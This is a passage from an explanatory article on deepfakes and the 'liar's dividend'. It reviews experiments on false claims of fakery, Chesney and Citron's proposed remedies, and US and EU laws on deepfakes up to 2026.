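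The claims mostly failed against video. In one study, blaming opponents helped discredit a filmed scandal, but Schiff and colleagues treat that result as an exception. Chesney and Citron expected deepfakes to make recordings deniable, but the experiments found the dividend mainly where there was no recording to deny. Claiming misinformation was also only "at least as effective" as a plain denial. If "that never happened" works about as well as "that is a deepfake", much of the benefit comes from lying in general, and public knowledge of deepfakes adds little.

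Two limits of the study favour Chesney and Citron's argument. The researchers published in February 2024, and people may trust video less now that convincing fakes are cheap to make. They also tested text and video but not audio alone. Fouts was denying audio recordings, and cloned voices were the first convincing fakes to become cheap. A politician caught on an audio recording today may have a better chance of denying it successfully than the politicians caught on video in these experiments did.

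The claims did not consistently reduce people's belief in the scandal, either. Some participants may have accepted that the scandal was real and supported the politician anyway, because the denial gave them a reason to stay loyal. That would still be a liar's dividend, but better detection software would not reduce it.

### Does warning people add to the doubt?

Citron's line about doubting the truth is about the general public, and the British political scientists Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick tested a similar claim. They showed a representative UK sample of 2,005 people one of three versions of a well-known BuzzFeed video, in which the comedian Jordan Peele uses a deepfake of Barack Obama to insult Trump. One group saw a four-second clip of the insult, another saw the first 26 seconds, and a third saw the whole video, in which Peele appears and explains the trick. The researchers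 then asked whether Obama had ever called Trump by the name used in the clip, and counted "I don't know" as uncertainty.

Vaccari and Chadwick found no evidence that the deceptive clips misled people, but the clips left many unsure, and those who were unsure trusted news on social media less. In *Deepfakes are here. These deceptive videos erode trust in all news media*, they warn of a spiral in which uncertainty leads to distrust, distrust to cynicism, and cynicism to careless sharing. Their experiment covers only the beginning of that spiral. Schiff and colleagues generally found no loss of trust in the media when politicians falsely dismissed stories as misinformation, but they asked about the media as a whole, and their participants were responding to a politician's excuse, not to a deepfake.

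In *Deep Fakes*, Chesney and Citron acknowledge that their own advice has a drawback, because the liar's dividend grows as the public becomes better educated about deepfakes. The same problem arose at the 2019 hearing, where Schiff warned of the liar's dividend and two of the witnesses then recommended more public awareness. Citron also called for more education in her talk, which itself taught the public about deepfakes.

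Ayyub told The World that for a time she did not want to discuss deepfakes in interviews, because many people in India had not heard of them and she feared the publicity would give a weapon to men with a grudge against a woman.

There is some evidence that general warnings backfire. In survey experiments published in 2022, Americans warned about deepfakes became more likely to disbelieve real political videos, and no better at recognising fakes. Vaccari and Chadwick's results are more encouraging, since people who saw Peele explain the trick were less unsure about the insult than those who saw only a clip. But everyone in their study watched a video, so it can't show whether the full version, which ends with a warning about deepfakes, made people more or less trusting than before.

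Citron's talk probably added little to the doubt on its own. A few million plays is a small number compared with years of news coverage, and the public was already worried. Schiff and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in which 90% of Americans said that altered videos and images cause confusion. But the talk and the essay contribute to a general message that seeing is no longer believing, and a dishonest politician can use that message without having heard of either.

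Feldman suggested to Citron that the trouble might be temporary, since people once accepted photographs of fairies and spirits and later learned not to. Citron agreed that liars might benefit only for a time, but she saw a danger in people learning to distrust recordings, because those who trust none may fall back on what they already believe. Knowing that photographs can be faked also does not help people identify the fakes.

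Information that gives people a reason to believe or doubt a particular recording seems to help. A fact-check removed the liar's advantage in the experiment by Schiff and colleagues, and Ukraine's advance warning made the fake surrender video easier to dismiss. A politician who falsely calls a real recording a deepfake is relying on the audience having only a general warning that recordings can be faked.

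## What remedies did Citron and Chesney propose, and what has become law?

Fact-checkers can respond to a fake only after people have seen it. In the *Foreign Affairs* essay, Chesney and Citron also consider how to stop fakes earlier and how to punish the people behind them. They discuss three technical remedies and two legal ones, and expect none of them to solve the problem.

### Detection, provenance and alibis

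In June 2018, computer scientists at Dartmouth College and the University at Albany announced a program that detected deepfakes by their subjects' odd blinking. Chesney and Citron expected forgers to respond by training their networks on footage of normal blinking. Even an excellent detector might be too slow, because a fake can spread widely before anyone tests it. In *Deep Fakes*, they add that software on the big platforms would not protect someone whose fake circulates among only a few people. They quote Hany Farid's view that a conclusive test was decades away.

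David Doermann, who had run a media forensics programme for the Pentagon's research agency, testified alongside Citron at the House Intelligence Committee in June 2019. He said that with the right hardware he could tell with high confidence, in 15 to 20 minutes, whether a particular video was fake. Nobody could yet do this for everything people upload, and compressing a video could destroy the traces he relied on. Ordinary users are still badly equipped to detect fakes, as the Brennan Center's chatbot tests showed.

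With digital provenance, a phone or camera attaches a verifiable record to each file it creates, so anyone can later compare a suspected fake with the original. Chesney and Citron thought this ideal in theory, but nearly every recording device would have to attach such records, and the major platforms would have to refuse uploads without them. They considered both unlikely. Manufacturers would wait until the technology was cheap and customers wanted it, and the first platform to reject ordinary videos would lose users to less strict competitors.

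Manufacturers have since made some progress. A group of companies including Adobe and Microsoft developed an open standard called C2PA, which records where a file came from and how it has been edited, and some cameras and phones now support it. But platforms still let people post material without such a record, and they let through fakes that carry a watermark, including the picture of Nicolás Maduro marked with Google's SynthID. Most genuine recordings still have no provenance record, so the lack of one is not evidence that a recording is fake.

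The most speculative remedy is the authenticated alibi service, which would log a customer's life continuously so that the customer could disprove a fake. Chesney and Citron expect politicians and celebrities to be the first buyers. A provider might supply wearable recorders, store the data and arrange for platforms to check it quickly when a suspicious clip appeared. The service would also reduce other people's privacy, since customers would record everyone around them and employers might make staff take part. *Deep Fakes* adds that people who refused could look as if they had something to hide, and that the provider would be tempted to sell access to its data. Chesney and Citron urge caution about encouraging such services.

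A year later Citron recommended a version far less intrusive than recording a whole life. She told Boston University that presidential campaigns should track where their candidate was at every moment, so that they could answer a fake with documents. She regretted that this meant "self-surveillance" but said that campaigns had to do it. Her advice illustrates the pressure the article describes, in which fear of fakes persuades people to give up privacy they would rather keep.

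### Why they rejected a ban

Chesney and Citron oppose a general ban on deepfakes because manipulating a recording is not harmful in itself. A ban could cover routine edits that make a video clearer, as well as art, satire and history lessons. Lawmakers could limit it to fakes that cause serious harm and were meant to deceive, but officials might still use it against people who mocked them, since a parodist's intent is often debatable.

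They also thought a ban would probably be unconstitutional. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about having received military medals. Six of the nine justices concluded, for different reasons, that "falsity alone" does not remove First Amendment protection from speech. Of the six, four would have allowed the government to punish lies intended to cause a legally recognised harm, and two would have weighed the harm a law prevents against the damage it does to free speech. The three dissenters would not have protected harmful lies that serve no legitimate purpose.

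Since all nine justices accepted that the government may regulate some harmful falsehoods, Chesney and Citron concluded that carefully written laws against particular uses of deepfakes could survive a First Amendment challenge. Those uses include defamation of private individuals, fraud, threats, blackmail and incitement to imminent violence. Laws against impersonating officials are also fairly safe, because a lie about who is speaking makes it harder for listeners to judge what they hear. Courts have repeatedly struck down bans on election lies, and Chesney and Citron thought deepfakes might not change that, though they gave a law against impersonating candidates a better chance.

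Victims could already sue for defamation and emotional distress, among other claims. But a victim has to identify the person who made the fake, bring that person before a court and pay for the case, and the publicity from a lawsuit may draw more viewers to the fake. Criminal law also had gaps. At the hearing, Representative Denny Heck asked whether the attack on Rana Ayyub would have been a crime in the United States, and Citron said whoever started it would probably have escaped prosecution. Cyberstalking laws require repeated conduct by the same person, but in an online mob one person may post the picture and another the victim's address.

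Citron told the committee that she and Mary Anne Franks, another law professor, were drafting a model statute to fill some of these gaps. It would cover harmful false impersonations, and she described it as a narrow ban on manufactured videos that amount to criminal defamation. She expected even a good statute to have a modest effect, because prosecutors would still have to find the offender and have jurisdiction.

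### Should platforms be liable?

Platforms are much easier to find than anonymous forgers, but Section 230 protects them from most lawsuits over what their users post. In the essay, Chesney and Citron suggest that Congress could make platforms liable for fraudulent and harmful material unless they had made reasonable efforts to find and remove it. They compare this with a German law that fined social media companies for failing to remove racist or threatening posts within 24 hours of a report. But they warn that nervous companies might delete too much, users might censor themselves, and small firms might be unable to afford the moderation and lawyers that large ones could. They find it "far from obvious" that the benefits would outweigh the harm to free expression.

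Six months after the essay appeared, Citron told the House committee that it was time to amend Section 230. She proposed adding a few words so that the provision protected only a service "that engages in reasonable content moderation practices". Other services could be sued as the publishers of their users' posts.

Citron had already proposed something similar with the legal writer Benjamin Wittes, and she and Chesney adopt the idea in *Deep Fakes*, so the essay is the exception rather than evidence that she changed her mind. The article also offers safeguards against the problems the essay raises. Congress could cap damages, discourage suits meant to silence people, and require victims to notify a platform and give it time to respond before suing. It could also give the amendment an expiry date and collect data on removals, so that it would know whether platforms were deleting too much when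 it decided on renewal.

The slowed-down video of Nancy Pelosi became the test case at the hearing. YouTube had deleted it, while Facebook had labelled it as false and limited its spread. Citron thought Facebook should have removed it too, and that platforms should by default remove any manipulated video they identify as misrepresenting what someone said or did.

Jim Himes, a Democrat, called this one of the scarier things he had heard that morning. He saw a difference between a video posted by Russia and the same video published as satire by *Mad* magazine. Clint Watts, a researcher on influence operations, pointed out that the satirical newspaper *The Onion* had used manipulated photographs for a joke about Joe Biden waxing a car in the White House driveway. Watts preferred a triage system that would send clips being shared unusually fast to human reviewers, who could add labels and context.

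Citron agreed that satire should stay online. She defended Facebook's decision to keep a deepfake of its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that two artists had made to test the company's rules. But it can be hard to tell what counts as satire, because someone who slows down a politician's speech can also call it a joke.

Devin Nunes, the committee's senior Republican, asked who would decide. He thought any filter would reflect the politics of the people who built it, and complained that platforms mostly banned conservatives. Citron replied that deepfakes could not be filtered automatically, and that she wanted platforms to respond to reports and to videos going viral. When Nunes objected that her amendment depended on the meaning of "reasonable", she pointed to negligence law, in which courts regularly decide whether someone took reasonable care. She said the law often begins by protecting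 a new industry from liability, then overreacts with strict liability before settling on negligence. She added that ten years of content moderation had produced practices courts could use as a guide.

Her reply answers the charge of vagueness better than the charge of bias. A court could examine whether a platform has enough moderators or answers complaints promptly, but would have much more trouble deciding whether it treats both parties fairly. Citron's amendment would partly avoid that problem because courts would judge a platform's overall approach, not its individual decisions. Facebook could therefore have left the Pelosi video up and kept its immunity, as long as its moderation was generally reasonable. Her view of the video was advice that the amendment would not have forced platforms to follow.

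### What Congress has done

Congress has not made Section 230 immunity depend on reasonable moderation. Its main response so far is the Take It Down Act of 2025, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people, including deepfakes, without their consent. A single post can violate the law, so it covers much of the gap Heck and Citron discussed.

The Act also requires platforms to give people a way to report such images. Platforms must remove reported images and any copies within 48 hours, according to a government notice in Hays Post's *Was your intimate image shared online without your consent?* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces this duty and sent warning letters to a dozen websites in May 2026. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) directs people to a website where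 they can report platforms that miss the deadline. In their article, Chesney and Citron expected the FTC's role to be quite limited, partly because Section 230 shielded platforms and partly because the agency's powers mainly concern commercial deception. Congress got around both obstacles by giving the FTC a specific duty to enforce.

The removal rule is closer to the German law in the essay than to Citron's standard of reasonableness. A deadline is easier to enforce, since the agency only has to establish that a request was valid and that the image stayed up. But it also encourages platforms to delete images before checking whether they are unlawful. A platform risks a penalty for leaving up an unlawful image but not for removing a lawful one in good faith, and the Act gives the person who posted the image no procedure for objecting. Chesney and Citron had wanted platforms to notify users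 of removals and let them appeal. Excessive deletion is less of a danger than it would be under a law on political fakes, because this one covers only intimate images.

Victims still lack a federal right to sue over sexual deepfakes. The DEFIANCE Act would create one, and the Senate passed it on 13 January 2026. According to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), it would let a victim sue anyone who knowingly made or shared such an image without consent, or who asked for and received one. Damages would be $150,000, or $250,000 if the image was connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment, and victims would have ten years to sue.

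The bill deals with several of the obstacles Chesney and Citron identified. Fixed damages and the possibility of recovering legal fees would make a case easier to afford, and a victim could sue under a pseudonym to avoid drawing more attention to the image. Labelling the image as fake would not be a defence, which fits Citron's view that a label cannot repair the invasion of sexual privacy. But a victim who cannot identify the maker could sue only people who shared or requested the image.

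The House had not voted on the bill when the media personality Paris Hilton went to the Capitol on 17 November to ask for a vote. Hilton said that more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her existed online, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026). In *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*, the digital rights group Fight for the Future supports the bill as specific enough to avoid affecting other online speech. The group warns that supporters will have to start again if the House does not vote before Congress adjourns.

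A broader bill, the NO FAKES Act, would give people a federal right over AI-generated copies of their voice and likeness. Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026) reports that platforms could be liable for up to $750,000 per work and would have to monitor for copies as well as respond to complaints. It appears that the same bill then cleared the Senate Judiciary Committee, though Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel* reports that several senators wanted to resolve First Amendment concerns before a full vote. A bill that covers likenesses in general can affect more parody and commentary than one limited to sexual images.

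### Challenges in the states, and labels in Europe

State laws on election deepfakes have met the resistance that Chesney and Citron predicted. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws challenged by several companies and Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody video of Kamala Harris with a cloned voice. Himes and Watts had worried about this kind of satire. The judge held that one law, which required large platforms to block or label deceptive election fakes, conflicted with Section 230. He held that the other, which restricted people from distributing such fakes, violated the First Amendment.

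Minnesota has tried to ban "nudification" technology, which turns ordinary pictures of people into nude or sexual ones. xAI, the company behind Grok, sued to block the law in the summer of 2026. Mike Masnick, who edits the technology site Techdirt, condemns both the apps and Grok but thinks xAI has a good case because the law is far too broad. Regulating the tool has a practical advantage, since a company is much easier to find than its anonymous users. But a law against a technology can also reach harmless uses, which is the problem Chesney and Citron saw in a general ban.

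People have also sued xAI over images that Grok made, as Masnick reports in another post. Citron's proposals for Section 230 concerned websites that host their users' fakes. Section 230 may help xAI less than it helps those websites, because it protects companies only from liability for what someone else created, and Grok generates the images itself.

The European Union relies more on labels. Its AI Act requires companies to mark AI-generated output in a way software can detect. Organisations and professionals who publish deepfakes must also disclose that the content is artificial, though the disclosure rule is lighter for obvious satire and art. Citron told the House committee that creators of political advertisements could have a similar duty, but she conceded to Heck that American law could not reach creators abroad. She also thought labels were inadequate for some defamatory fakes, because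 people would believe the fakes anyway.

### Learning to live with lies

Chesney and Citron end the essay by arguing that democracies need resilience, because detection, lawsuits and moderation will catch only some fakes. They say people have to stop taking recordings at face value and resist accepting only what confirms what they already believe. Democracies will have to "learn how to live with lies", they write, which means continuing to argue about facts even though some of the evidence will be false. Citron told the committee that she wanted people to be sceptical "without being nihilistic", and that public education should cover the liar's dividend as well as deepfakes themselves.

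In her TED talk, Citron called for laws around the world against digital impersonations that invade privacy and ruin lives. According to TED's summary, she also wants to teach journalists to identify fakes, convince police that offenders are worth prosecuting, and help the public understand what is at stake for democracy. The appeal to police came from her earlier work on cyberstalking. She told the House committee that local officers often did not know how to get a warrant for the records that would identify an anonymous abuser. A new criminal law will achieve little if police do not know how to investigate complaints.

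The most practical advice came in September 2019, when Charlet and Citron (2019) gave presidential campaigns an eight-point plan in *Campaigns Must Prepare for Deepfakes*. Katherine Charlet had been the first director of the technology programme at the Carnegie Endowment, the think tank that published it. They advised each campaign to promise not to spread fakes of its opponents, to appoint a response team and to get a briefing from experts. Staff should learn the platforms' rules, know whom to contact there and at fact-checking organisations, and rehearse the ways a forger might attack their candidate. They should also keep original recordings to hand and prepare web pages for a rebuttal. If a fake appeared, the campaign should assess how harmful it was and how fast it was spreading, publish the evidence against it, and then speak directly to the groups of voters where it lingered.

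The plan is meant to save time when a fake appears just before a vote. Ukraine's response to the fake surrender video suggests that such preparation can work. In arguing for urgency, Charlet and Citron wrote that people are ten times more likely to spread fake news than accurate stories, which again misreports the Twitter study's tenfold figure.

Few campaigns seem to have followed the advice. Before the 2026 midterms, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Sarah McBride told the news site NOTUS that they were not aware of their campaigns developing any protocol for deepfake attacks. NOTUS's *Deepfakes Are Everywhere, and Many Campaigns Aren't Prepared* reports the same of the other lawmakers it interviewed, nearly all of whom said they were worried about deepfakes. Most of the eight points require only staff time before a deepfake appears, not new laws or technology.
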